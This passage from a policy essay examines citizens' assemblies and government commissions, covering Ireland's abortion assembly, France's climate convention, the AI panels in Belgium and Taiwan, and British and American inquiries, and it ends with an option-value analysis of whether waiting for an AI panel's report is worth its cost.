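Organisers usually invite a large random sample of the population, then pick the members at random from those who accept, using quotas so that the group resembles the country. Belgium's 2024 panel on AI had 60 members, drawn from 16,000 invitations, according to Agence Europe (2024). The organisers of the French climate convention set quotas for age, sex, education, region, employment, and whether people lived in a town or the countryside.

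Quotas can't remove every bias, because people who will give up several weekends to discuss the climate probably care more about it than people who won't. The organisers of Britain's climate assembly therefore also considered attitudes to climate change when choosing members. Courant (2021) points out in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* that the French organisers did not do this.

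The members first learn about the subject from specialists and campaigners, whom they can question. They then deliberate, mostly in small groups and often with a facilitator who makes sure everyone gets to speak. Finally, they vote on recommendations, which go into a report. Cambridge's hand-picked review board worked in a similar way.

Poll respondents have a few seconds to think and often no settled opinion, so the wording of a question strongly affects their answers, as it did in the 1985 British poll on embryo research. Assembly members have days to think and have to listen to people who disagree. Each member also casts one vote in a hundred rather than one in millions, which gives them more reason to study the question. Organisers therefore often present the result as what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity.

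Charles Girard disputes this in Verfassungsblog's *Lessons from the French Citizens’ Climate Convention* (2021). He argues that another group could hear the same evidence and reach a different conclusion, and that months of study make the members less like the public they came from. Both points seem right, and are good reasons not to treat an assembly's vote as the verdict of the people. But a government can still learn from an assembly which arguments persuade people with no professional stake in the matter.

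### Ireland and the Eighth Amendment

In 1983 the Eighth Amendment to Ireland's constitution gave the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's. It made almost all abortion illegal, and only a referendum could change it. In 2016 the government asked an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by the judge Mary Laffoy, to consider the amendment and several less contentious subjects.

Supporters of repeal complained that ministers were using the assembly to postpone a decision that divided their own party. They had reason to be suspicious, because the delay kept the ban in force while the assembly met, and women who wanted an abortion still had to travel abroad, mostly to Britain.

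The members heard experts from both sides over four weekends (Irish Examiner, *Latest*) and voted by secret ballot in April 2017. They voted 79 to 12 against keeping the clause as it stood (Business Post, *Huge support for vote on Eighth Amendment*). They then voted 51 to 38 to replace it with a provision explicitly authorising parliament to legislate on abortion (The Irish Times, *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*). In a further ballot on what the law should allow, 64% supported abortion on request (The University Times, 2017).

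A parliamentary committee considered Laffoy's report that autumn, and in December 2017 it recommended making abortion legal in the first 12 weeks of pregnancy without requiring the woman to give a reason. The committee wanted to delete the constitutional clause. On its attorney general's advice, the government instead offered voters a replacement clause that let parliament legislate, which was close to what the assembly had proposed. On 25 May 2018, about 1.4 million of the 2.1 million people who voted chose to repeal the ban (Gallagher and Gittleson, 2018, *Largely Roman Catholic Ireland votes 2-to-1 to repeal abortion ban*). Parliament passed a law with the 12-week limit that December.

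The referendum took place less than two years after parliament approved the assembly, so if ministers had hoped to shelve the question, they failed. The wait produced a more liberal proposal than many politicians had expected.

The assembly's influence on voters is harder to show. In a poll published in March 2017, a month before the members voted, only 16% of the public wanted to keep the amendment as it was, according to Newstalk's *Citizens Assembly reconvenes for final time*. The assembly therefore can't have created the majority for some kind of change, although many people who wanted change might not have wanted abortion on request. Even if voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote Yes, that wouldn't prove much, because people who follow politics closely differ from other voters in many ways.

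Amnesty International Ireland (2018), which campaigned for a Yes vote, credited the assembly's members with helping to produce the result. The assembly most likely helped by influencing politicians. It gave them a specific proposal and evidence that a random group of citizens would support it after hearing the arguments against it. A party leader who was afraid of the subject could then say she was responding to the assembly.

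### France and the "unfiltered" promise

The French convention grew out of the Yellow Vest protests, which began in 2018 over a fuel tax. President Emmanuel Macron's government asked 150 citizens how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised in April 2019 that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum, or into force by executive order.

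People understood the promise in different ways. *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020) describes it as covering the most fully developed proposals. Thierry Pech co-chaired the convention's governance committee. The prime minister's letter to the body that hosted the convention committed the government only to a public response. Macron could not have guaranteed that the proposals would become law, because only parliament can pass laws, but he could have sent parliament the members' texts unchanged.

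The members met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020. They worked in five groups of 30, each on a different subject, so most of them voted on measures their own group had not examined. Courant, who observed the sessions, also saw a representative of the ecology ministry speak to all the members for 50 minutes, while a speaker from a think tank that favoured lower economic growth got five. The members approved their final report with 95% of the votes cast, according to the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2020). The report's 149 proposals included a crime of "ecocide", compulsory home insulation, a tax on heavy cars and a ban on domestic flights where a train took less than four hours.

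Macron immediately rejected three proposals: a tax on dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Ministers then negotiated the rest with industry and the members, and weakened or dropped many. When critics reminded Macron of his promise, he replied that what 150 citizens had written was not "the Bible or the Koran". He had announced a referendum on adding environmental protection to the constitution, but the government abandoned it in July 2021 after the Senate objected to the word "guarantees".

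Courant reports that at their last session, in February 2021, the members gave the government 3 out of 10. According to Modern Ghana, their average marks by subject ranged from 3.4 for housing to 4.1 for governance.

The members were partly to blame, because they had voted against putting most of their proposals to a referendum for fear that voters would reject them. Some later regretted it. Courant says studies show the public would have approved almost all of the proposals. If so, the members misjudged the people they were supposed to resemble. But a measure that polls well can still lose a referendum after opponents campaign against it.

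### Why nobody agrees how much France adopted

Estimates of how many proposals the government carried out range from a tenth to nearly all. The government claimed in early 2021 that it had implemented 75 and was implementing another 71. That June, Courant counted 10% as accepted without modification. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* that 20% had been implemented as written and another 51% in a modified form.

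| Count | Implemented | Modified or in progress | Rejected or not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government, early 2021 | 75 of 149 (50%) | 71 in progress (48%) | 3 (2%) |
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% modified | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% modified | 29% |

Part of the difference is timing. Courant counted while the main climate bill was still before parliament, which adopted it that July. Governments can also take up a proposal years later, so an early count tends to be too low.

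The larger problem is deciding what counts as implementation. The members wanted the state to spend €200 million a year on cycling, for example, but the government's cycling fund received less, as the campaign network Réseau Action Climat (2020) complained. A minister can call this proposal implemented, a researcher can call it modified, and a campaigner can call it a failure. The government's figures add up to 146 proposals, all except the three that Macron had rejected. Its count therefore shows little more than that officials were doing something about each of the 146.

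Averchenkova and colleagues' count seems the most useful because it separates full from partial adoption and allows time for slow decisions. They also found that some recommendations had not been part of established political debate before the convention. This is fairly good evidence of influence, because a government is less likely to have been planning a measure that hardly anyone was discussing. The government favoured incentives over regulation and responded better to detailed proposals than to vague ones.

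### Which proposals get adopted

Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry-picking participation*, tested this kind of selection on a much larger scale. In 2014 they used official records and 162 interviews to check what had become of 611 proposals from 39 public participation exercises that Spanish local authorities ran between 2007 and 2011. They required evidence of action, so a proposal that officials had accepted and then forgotten counted as rejected.

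Excluding cases with contradictory evidence, 36% of the proposals had been fully implemented. The authorities had modified or partly implemented about half of the rest and rejected the other half. Font and colleagues then estimated how much each of several factors changed a proposal's chance of full implementation, holding the others constant.

| Factor | Chance of full implementation |
|---|---|
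| Strong support from both politicians and civil servants | 46%, against 17% without it |
| Cost to the authority | 49% if low, 24% if high |
| Money available from outside | 49%, against 31% without it |
| Challenge to existing policy | 26%, against 42% for proposals that did not challenge it |
| Quality of the process (facilitators, good information and outside consultants) | 45% with all three, 24% with none |
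| Participatory budgeting, in which residents help to allocate public money | 51%, against 30% for other processes |

Support from inside the authority was the strongest predictor, while the town's size, wealth and experience of public participation made no significant difference. The 36% therefore overstates how far residents changed policy, since officials would have done some of these things anyway. The figure for official support may also be too high, because the researchers asked about it years later, when people may have remembered favouring whatever got built.

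Most of the processes were budgeting or planning exercises, advisory councils and consultations, rather than assemblies chosen by lot, and the proposals were often small. A government would find it harder to quietly drop the result of a national assembly on abortion than a plan to pave a road, because the assembly attracts far more attention. Even so, the French government seems to have been similarly selective.

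### Belgium's panel on AI

Belgium's foreign ministry used the country's presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024 to convene a citizens' panel on AI. Its 60 members met over three weekends between February and April to discuss what direction the EU should take on AI in the coming years.

*A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, sets out the panel's nine messages. Members said, for example, that AI should help workers without replacing them and that Europe should pay for training, perhaps through a tax on robots. They also worried about deepfakes, AI's use of energy and resources, and the power of a few foreign companies. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the panel, describes the result on its page *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* as a vision of what is and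 isn't desirable rather than a list of recommendations. A government can welcome such a vision without changing anything, and its uptake is almost impossible to measure.

The timing was worse, because negotiators had already agreed the text of the EU's AI Act when the panel first met. An announcement on the Press Club Brussels site acknowledged that the Act still did not fully address the members' concerns, particularly about deepfakes and the environment. The members presented their results to decision-makers on 25 May, two weeks before Belgium's federal election and five weeks before its presidency ended. That left the government that had asked for the advice little time to use it.

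Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, congratulated the members in a speech and said she hoped politicians would learn to trust citizens more. If anyone in government answered the nine messages individually, the reply attracted little notice. The members had asked for follow-up, and said they were surprised by how little interest the Belgian media had shown. A panel can't do much to structure public debate if hardly anyone has heard of it. In France, by contrast, about seven in ten people had heard of the climate convention's proposals by June 2020, according to a poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2020).

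Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, go further in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They accuse its organisers of using citizens to legitimise policies that the EU had already chosen and that suited large technology companies, such as more investment in AI and partnerships with business. The late start fits this accusation, but the members' report fits it less well. In it, the members warn that monopolies could endanger democracy and ask whether the current economic model is viable, which the companies are unlikely to have wanted. A milder criticism is easier to defend: the government got credit for listening to citizens when it was too late for them to affect the main law.

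### Taiwan's deliberation and the law on fraud

On 23 March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online deliberation with two universities and a research institute. According to *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 447 citizens met in small groups to discuss how to use AI against false information, deepfakes and forged media. One question was whether the government should rely more on large platforms to regulate themselves or increase its own oversight.

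The organisers surveyed participants before and after the deliberation. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity, and 85.5% supported substantial fines for platforms that harmed it by misusing AI. *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している* quotes ministry figures showing that these shares had fallen slightly, by 3.2 and 4.4 percentage points respectively. Since almost nine in ten participants had agreed beforehand, an ordinary poll would have found much the same. The deliberation added some evidence that support would survive a discussion of the opposing arguments.

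The government then moved quickly. On 9 May the cabinet approved bills that would require platforms carrying advertising to help identify, report and remove fraudulent content (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). Platforms that refused would risk heavy fines or even suspension. The legislature passed the anti-fraud law in July. Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time of the deliberation, says that no party had a majority and that lawmakers passed the measures "without a cooldown period" (Tang). On that account, the panel helped speed up a decision, whereas governments elsewhere have often used panels to delay one.

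Tang organised the deliberation and so has a reason to think well of it. According to Yu's study of Taiwan's response to foreign disinformation, *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (2024), the government had prioritised fraud since 2022. In May 2023 the legislature had already raised the maximum sentence for fraud using deepfakes to seven years (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan amends criminal law to curb fraud using deepfakes*, 2023). So officials probably didn't draft the whole package in the 47 days between the deliberation and the cabinet's decision. The law also covers only fraud, whereas the participants discussed false information in general.

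Taiwan would probably have passed an anti-fraud law in 2024 or soon afterwards anyway. The deliberation may still have made it easier to impose duties on the platforms, because a minority government could tell the opposition that large majorities of ordinary people supported those duties.

### An assembly in Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center (2025), part of a technical university in Lausanne, has since held a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. The members met in person for four full days to discuss their concerns and expectations and draw up proposals for the political authorities and the wider community. The centre surveyed residents of the region about AI beforehand and published the results alongside the proposals. Readers can compare residents' initial views with what the panel wanted after four days of discussion, although the two groups were not the same people.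 Because a university centre ran the assembly, no minister was expecting its advice, unlike in Ireland and France.

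## What studies of many commissions have found

Cambridge, California and the other cases are too few and too different to show what panels usually do. Some researchers have instead compared dozens or hundreds of commissions, or tested how people react to invented ones. Most of these studies cover either American commissions or British public inquiries, which ministers set up to establish what went wrong in a disaster or scandal. Findings about inquiries apply only partly to AI panels, which mostly recommend rules for the future rather than investigate past events. *The politics of policy inquiry commissions* (Hesstvedt and Christiansen, 2021) points out that research on policy commissions has mostly treated them as groups of experts or organised interests, rather than asking when appointing one suits the party in power.

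### Why governments appoint commissions

One common explanation for why ministers appoint inquiries is blame avoidance. In 1986 the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians would rather escape blame than earn credit, because voters are more likely to notice and act on a loss than a gain. An inquiry may help a minister in trouble by looking decisive, giving the minister time until an election or a reshuffle, and keeping parliamentary committees or prosecutors away from the subject. But it may later find the minister at fault, so on this theory ministers should be more willing to appoint one when a company or a local council is likely to get the blame.

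Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested the theory on British data in *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010). He identified 620 issues between 1984 and 2003 that did not lead to an inquiry, and compared a random selection of them with those that did. Inquiries followed 6.6% of the issues. The decision to hold an inquiry depended strongly on short-term blame avoidance, how much coverage the issue got and how popular the government was. None of these measures how much there was to learn, although coverage may partly reflect seriousness, since newspapers usually write more about deadlier disasters.

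The study's main weakness as evidence about AI panels is that it leaves out commissions that advise on policy, which ministers have less reason to fear. Newsom's 2024 working group could conclude that his veto was a mistake, but it could not find him responsible for a death.

The American political scientist Amy Zegart disputed the idea that presidents appoint most commissions to deflect pressure. According to KPBS (2010), she looked at every presidential commission over 20 years and found some on subjects as obscure as Arctic research. In a 2004 article, she sorted commissions by purpose. Some are meant to win public support for what a president already wants to do, some to give officials facts and ideas, and others to bring rival groups together to work out a compromise.

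Zegart counted all the commissions, which kept her from judging them by the famous ones, which tend to follow scandals. But a president's purpose is hard to observe, and he can have more than one. California's working group, for example, supplied facts and ideas, but Newsom also announced it on the day of an unpopular veto. Zegart's conclusion is compatible with Sulitzeanu-Kenan's because he studied only issues that could have led to an investigation, while most of her commissions probably did not follow a scandal.

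### What an appointment does to public opinion

An inquiry may not reduce the blame ministers get, even if they hope it will. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006), in *If They Get It Right*, tested whether inquiries reduce blame in two online experiments with 474 British citizens. All read a short news story about a harmful arthritis drug that the authorities had approved and then been slow to withdraw. He based the story on Opren, a drug withdrawn in 1982 after 83 people had died.

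In the first experiment, half the participants also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate the affair. They held the minister just as responsible as the other half did.

In the second experiment, all participants also read a verdict on the health department's conduct, which either cleared the department or criticised it. Some were told the verdict came from the judge's inquiry. Others were told the same words came from a speech in Parliament, given by the minister if the verdict cleared the department and by the leader of the opposition if it criticised it. Participants then rated how unbiased the verdict was on a ten-point scale.

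| Source of the verdict | Cleared the department | Criticised the department |
|---|---|---|
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |

Participants trusted the judge much more than a politician when he criticised the department, but hardly more when he cleared it. A critical verdict raised the average score for responsibility from about 7.0 to 7.7 out of ten. Despite the gap in trust, this effect did not differ significantly between the judge and the politician.

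The experiment used a single story, and participants thought the criticism described it more accurately than the defence did. They may have distrusted the favourable report because they thought it was wrong, not because it favoured the government. They also read only a few paragraphs on a screen, whereas a real inquiry produces months of evidence that newspapers and politicians interpret for the public.

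The Hutton inquiry is a real case that fits the result. In 2003 Lord Hutton investigated the death of David Kelly, a scientist who had advised the Ministry of Defence. Lawyers and politicians praised his handling of the inquiry while it was under way, when most observers expected him to criticise the government. After he largely cleared the government, many of the same people ridiculed him, and public trust in Tony Blair hardly changed.

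A government should therefore not expect much from a panel's endorsement of its existing policy. If Clayton's task force concluded in February that the voluntary accord was working, people who doubted the accord would probably doubt the task force too.

Appointing a commission may still protect a leader from the complaint that he is doing nothing. Miller and Reeves (2017), in *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, used four survey experiments to compare a commission with other things a president might do. Their results cast doubt on whether the public sees commissions as especially credible or effective, but also suggest that a president can appoint one to look active without provoking a backlash. This is close to the first of Aucoin's reasons for appointing a commission. It is also consistent with the British experiment, since people can still blame a minister for the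 original failure while accepting that he is now dealing with it. However, these surveys record immediate reactions, and people may be less patient after a year without results.

### When a report leads to change

Tama (2011), in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, is more optimistic about what commissions achieve. He studied American national security commissions using a database, case studies and more than 200 interviews, and found them most valuable in a crisis, when politicians are under pressure to change something but often can't agree on what.

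*Crises, Commissions, and Reform* explains this with the idea of a focal point. Suppose most members of Congress would accept any of five plans for reorganising the intelligence agencies, but each faction prefers its own, so they may adopt none. If respected figures from both parties then publish one plan, it stands out from the others, and every faction can accept it without giving in to a rival.

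The best-known example is the 9/11 Commission, which Congress and President George W. Bush set up in November 2002, more than a year after the attacks. Bush had at first opposed it, but relatives of the victims campaigned until he gave way. Its five Republican and five Democratic members agreed unanimously on their report of July 2004. That December, Bush signed a law that created a national counterterrorism centre and the post of director of national intelligence.

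The commission's broad membership clearly helped, because neither party could call the report an attack by the other. It is less clear that speed helped, since the commission reported almost three years after the attacks, though the law followed only five months later. The report came out during a presidential campaign, when looking complacent about terrorism would have hurt either candidate, so the date may have mattered more than how quickly the commission worked.

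The 9/11 Commission had a broad mandate to explain how the attacks had happened and how to prevent others. Congress reorganised the executive branch but largely ignored the advice to simplify its own overlapping committees, which would have cost some members their power. Tama observes that reforms inspired by commissions often centralise policy, and that presidents can use them to gain control over agencies. A president is therefore likely to welcome that sort of advice.

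A panel appointed for poor reasons can also bring about change. Tama begins his book with the Robb-Silberman Commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, which Bush appointed in February 2004. Expectations were low because Bush's reasons were plainly political. The White House accepted 70 of the commission's 74 recommendations. Accepting advice can mean little, as with Australia's rapid review, but the American agencies did make some real changes. The FBI, for example, merged its intelligence and counterterrorism work into a new branch.

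Bipartisan support did not get the Iraq Study Group's proposal adopted. In December 2006 its ten members, again divided equally between the parties, unanimously proposed withdrawing most combat troops by early 2008. A month later Bush announced that he would send more than 20,000 additional troops. A focal point helps people who want to agree on something, so the proposal did not sway Bush, who had a different plan.

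Tama's sample probably makes commissions look more effective than they would be on AI. As with the National Security Commission on AI, much of these commissions' advice was about how the government should organise itself, and few companies stood to lose money from it. Interviews are also a doubtful way to measure influence, because people who worked on or with a commission may remember it as more important than it was.

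Other observers are less impressed with the record. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told KPBS that the 9/11 Commission was unusual. He said he had shelves of reports on secrecy going back 50 years that had "produced no policy consequences whatsoever".

A report can also affect public debate far more than it affects the law. After riots in Detroit in 1967, President Johnson appointed a commission under Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois. Its report, which blamed white institutions for the conditions in black neighbourhoods, sold more than two million copies. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2011), it produced no significant changes in policy. That may be slightly unfair, because the commission recommended a federal law against housing discrimination and Congress passed one in April 1968. But Congress had been debating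 such a law for two years, and the final vote came days after the murder of Martin Luther King, so it's hard to give the commission much of the credit.

### Follow-up in Britain

In 2017 the UK's Institute for Government reviewed 68 inquiries held since 1990 and found that parliamentary select committees had fully followed up only six. In most cases, therefore, Parliament had no systematic account of what ministers had done. The figure doesn't measure how many recommendations governments adopted, because they may carry out some that nobody checks.

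*How government inquiries succeed* (Institute for Government, 2025) reports that inquiries have become more numerous, longer and more expensive, and that governments and public bodies still too often fail to deliver change. Emma Norris, the institute's deputy director, told the New Statesman (2025) that survivors and victims bear most of the responsibility for getting recommendations carried out, and have to use the media to put pressure on politicians. Relatives of those killed on 11 September pressed politicians in much the same way. Members of the 9/11 Commission also raised private money after it closed and publicly graded the government on each recommendation, which few other panels have done.

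A House of Lords committee that studied the subject in 2024 called for formal monitoring by a parliamentary committee. It largely agreed with a Lords committee that had reported ten years earlier and, according to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries under scrutiny*, strongly criticised the government for not carrying out that committee's recommendations. Norris's institute and various campaigners want a state body, similar to the National Audit Office, to collect recommendations and track what happens to them. A government can satisfy a duty to respond with one letter, as Australia's did in April 2026. Either arrangement would go further, because the monitor could ask again a year later.

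Monitoring would not give ministers a reason to agree with a report. The Nuffield Foundation's *New report urges overhaul of UK public inquiries system* summarises a 2026 report by the law professor Andrew Williams. He notes that ministers alone decide whether to hold an inquiry, even when they are responsible for the institution under investigation. He also concludes that inquiries cost significantly more than their benefits justify. This is hard to judge, because the main benefit of a good inquiry may be preventing a disaster that would otherwise have happened.

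People want more from an inquiry than uptake of its recommendations. *The New Politics of Public Inquiries* (Flinders, 2024) describes a newer view in which social healing and collective catharsis are among an inquiry's core functions. These functions matter much less for a panel on frontier AI, at least while AI incidents have had few identifiable victims.

### Whether attention falls while a panel sits

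In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle". At first only specialists and campaigners care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people believe society could solve the problem if it tried. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Some lose heart, others get bored, and another issue takes over. Finally the problem receives less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

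British politicians and journalists often accuse ministers of appointing inquiries to kick a problem "into the long grass", so that people forget it. *Scything the grass* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2007) tested whether press coverage of a problem falls faster after ministers appoint an inquiry. It took 40 British events between 1984 and 2003, 18 that led to an inquiry and 22 that did not, and counted articles about each in two broadsheet newspapers over eight weeks.

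Coverage fell steeply in both groups for two or three weeks and then more slowly. He found no significant difference between the groups in how fast it fell. A later review, *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* (2020), also reports no evidence that appointing an inquiry changes the amount of coverage.

When he compared events that had started with more similar levels of coverage, he found no sign that inquiries made coverage fall faster. His early analysis had seemed to support the accusation because it didn't account for which stories get inquiries. Ministers tend to appoint them for the biggest stories, which lose the most coverage in the first few weeks whether or not there is an inquiry. He suspects that journalists and politicians make the same mistake when they see a story fade soon after a minister announces an inquiry.

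With only 40 events, the study could have missed a modest effect. It also stopped after eight weeks, about as long as California's experts took in 2026 but a small part of the two years the Warnock committee sat. Within those limits, attention falls whether or not a government appoints a panel, but a panel gives the government a reason to put off its decision until that happens.

Whether such a delay improves the decision depends partly on what caused the alarm. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "availability cascades", in which people become more afraid because others are afraid. People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. Someone who knows little about a chemical hears that her neighbours are worried and takes this as evidence that it is dangerous. Others have doubts but keep quiet because they don't want to seem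 callous. Each person who speaks up makes the danger more familiar to the next, so a belief can become almost universal even though very few people have examined the facts. Activists, journalists and companies can start a cascade on purpose.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside an old chemical dump. In the late 1970s, fear about the site led to the evacuation of hundreds of families and helped bring about an expensive federal law on toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the evidence of harm to residents was much weaker than the public believed. They wanted to shield officials from sudden public demands, partly by having experts review the science and by comparing the costs and benefits of regulation.

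An advisory panel would be only a weak version of this remedy. It can review the science, but the politicians who receive its report still answer to voters. Kuran and Sunstein also accepted that a cascade can do good by drawing attention to a neglected danger. The psychologist Paul Slovic goes further in defending the public. He argues that ordinary people care about things a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether those at risk had any choice, and that experts have no special authority over how much these things should matter.

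Downs's cycle also gives a reason not to wait. He noticed that agencies and programmes created at the height of an alarm usually outlast public interest and keep working on the problem. A government that waits for calm may make a better decision, but it may also no longer be under pressure to make one. Supporters of British embryo research gained from the wait after 1985 largely because they kept campaigning.

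The alarm about AI in 2026 doesn't look like a pure cascade, because some of the events behind it did not depend on rumour. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in to its systems, and OpenAI disclosed the one at the Medicare portal. The claim of tens of thousands of incidents could more easily have spread by repetition.

Attention also did not rise and fall just once. The July break-in was followed by new disclosures in August and September, and by California's lawsuit in November, two days before Newsom's experts reported. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's method would not capture this well, because he tried to separate each event from similar ones. When he counted articles about the 1996 Dunblane school shooting, for instance, he excluded those mainly about a mass shooting in Tasmania weeks later. He did find that many calls for inquiries repeated earlier ones, often after new information or a similar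 event. If AI incidents keep happening, a government that appoints a panel to let attention fall may receive the report just as attention peaks again.

### Hard questions and low uptake

Comparing how often governments act with and without a panel is misleading if they send panels the questions they find hardest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government without a panel acts on 80% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, and that a panel doubles its chance of acting on a hard question to 20%. If it appoints panels for all the hard questions and none of the easy ones, an observer will see action in 20% of the cases with a panel and 80% of those without, and may conclude that panels prevent action even though they doubled the chance of it on hard questions.

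Britain's long argument over who should pay for elderly care shows how hard such questions can be. In 2011 a commission led by the economist Andrew Dilnot proposed a limit on what anyone would have to pay over a lifetime. Parliament legislated for a limit in 2014, but successive governments postponed it, and a new government cancelled the plan in 2024. The commission had designed a workable scheme, but ministers still had to find the money. Norris told the New Statesman that no commission can avoid that kind of political choice.

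Many public inquiries begin with a problem that others have failed to solve. According to the Institute for Government, the inquiries into infected blood and the Post Office's wrongful prosecutions both followed several earlier investigations and long campaigns by victims.

Selection can also make panels look more effective than they are. If ministers have already chosen a policy and appoint a panel that they expect to endorse it, uptake will be high whatever the panel contributes. This is consistent with the importance of official support in Font and colleagues' Spanish study. Because the two kinds of selection distort uptake in opposite directions, average uptake across many panels is a poor measure of how much panels achieve.

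Whether a commission's proposal counts as a failure can depend on when it is assessed. Early in 2001, a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of terrorist attacks on American soil and proposed a new agency for homeland security. Politicians largely ignored it, according to The Wilson Quarterly. An assessment that summer would have counted the proposal as a failure. In November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks of 11 September, President Bush signed a law creating a broadly similar agency, the Department of Homeland Security. The commission's advice had not changed, but the attacks had made it much harder for politicians to do nothing.

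## When waiting for a report is worth its cost

A government that waits for a panel's report gives up the chance to act today but expects to know more when it acts. In the 1970s, economists writing about wilderness worked out when waiting is worthwhile, and their reasoning applies to any decision that is hard to reverse.

### Option value

Suppose a government could dam a valley now or in ten years. If it waits, it can learn more about the valley's value and still build, but if it builds now and later learns that the valley was valuable, it can't restore what it flooded. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), showed that a government which only compares today's best estimates of costs and benefits will overlook this difference and build too readily. The French economist Claude Henry independently made the same argument that year. It holds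 even for a government that cares only about average results.

Economists call the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value". The OECD defines it as the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. Waiting has this value only if the commitment is hard to undo, its results are uncertain, and useful information is on the way. If nobody will learn anything about the valley in the next ten years, a government that waits that long will face the same choice and will have gone without electricity in the meantime.

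In a dispute over frontier AI, the activity may be harder to undo than a delay. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't retrieve copies others have downloaded. So if a panel will report in six months on what the model can do, the company has a reason to hold back the release until then.

But a rule can also be hard to undo. If a law makes every developer build a secure testing centre, the developers won't get their money back if a panel later finds that the tests were useless. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, just like the damage it is meant to prevent. The same argument then supports delaying the rule. A pause in training can also do permanent harm if it delays a medical discovery or lets a rival country overtake, which is what Clayton has in mind when he warns about not being first.

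Both sides can therefore appeal to option value, so it is more useful to compare a particular rule with a particular activity. A duty to report incidents imposes little burden and a legislature can repeal it, so waiting for a panel before adopting one gains little. The case for studying first is stronger for a licensing system that determines which companies may exist.

The argument also depends on where the information comes from. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. But sometimes people learn mainly by carrying out the activity, so stopping it also stops most of the learning. British embryo researchers could refute Lejeune only because they had kept working. Much of what governments know about AI agents likewise comes from running them. That weakens the case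 for a complete halt, but not for delaying a public release, because evaluators can test a model before the public can use it.

### Why control gets harder

In David Collingridge's dilemma, which AI researchers adapted as the "evidence dilemma", a choice also becomes harder to reverse over time. As a technology spreads, companies buy equipment, train staff and rearrange their work around it. A hospital that schedules its operations with an AI model can't go back to its old system in a week. Its suppliers and other hospitals in the same position will oppose a rule that requires it to switch back.

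A panel's evidence tends to improve as the government's ability to use it declines. Collingridge recommended choosing options whose mistakes come to light early and are easy to correct, rather than relying on better forecasting, which he didn't think would solve the problem. His advice applies to rules as well as technologies, since people come to depend on regulatory systems too. If California licenses AI auditors, they will have a reason to defend compulsory audits whether or not the audits work.

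### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A government must decide whether to restrict a technology that may be dangerous.

- The probability of danger is 0.3.
- A rule adopted now costs 20 if there is no danger. If there is danger, it prevents all loss, and its own cost is small enough to ignore.
- If there is danger and the government never adopts a rule, the loss is 100.
- A panel will discover the truth. While it works there is no rule, which costs 2 a month if there is danger.

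Acting now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14. Never acting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30.

Now suppose the panel takes nine months. If there is no danger, the government adopts no rule and loses nothing. If there is danger, the panel warns the government, which acts on the warning with probability *a*. The loss is then 9 × 2 = 18 if it acts and 100 if it doesn't. (The 100 already includes the 18.) The expected loss is

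0.3 × [18*a* + 100(1 − *a*)] = 30 − 24.6*a*.

This is below 14 only if *a* is greater than 16/24.6, or about 65%. For a two-month panel, the waiting loss is 4 and the expected loss is 30 − 28.8*a*, which is below 14 only if the probability that the government acts on a warning is above about 56%.

The monthly loss may grow over time. If it starts at 2 a month and rises smoothly, doubling every four months, the total after *m* months is (8/ln 2) × (2^(*m*/4) − 1), or about 43.4 over nine months and 4.8 over two. The expected losses are then roughly 30 − 17*a* and 30 − 28.6*a*, respectively. The table also includes the result for a slower doubling.

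| Monthly loss if there is danger | Nine-month panel beats acting now if *a* exceeds | Two-month panel beats acting now if *a* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 65% | 56% |
| Doubles every seven months | 75% | 56% |
| Doubles every four months | 94% | 56% |

The two lengths are close to those of California's panels of 2024–25 and 2026. If losses double every four months, waiting more than about nine months and ten days for a panel can't be better than acting now, even if the government is certain to follow its advice. If losses are constant, the limit is about 23 months.

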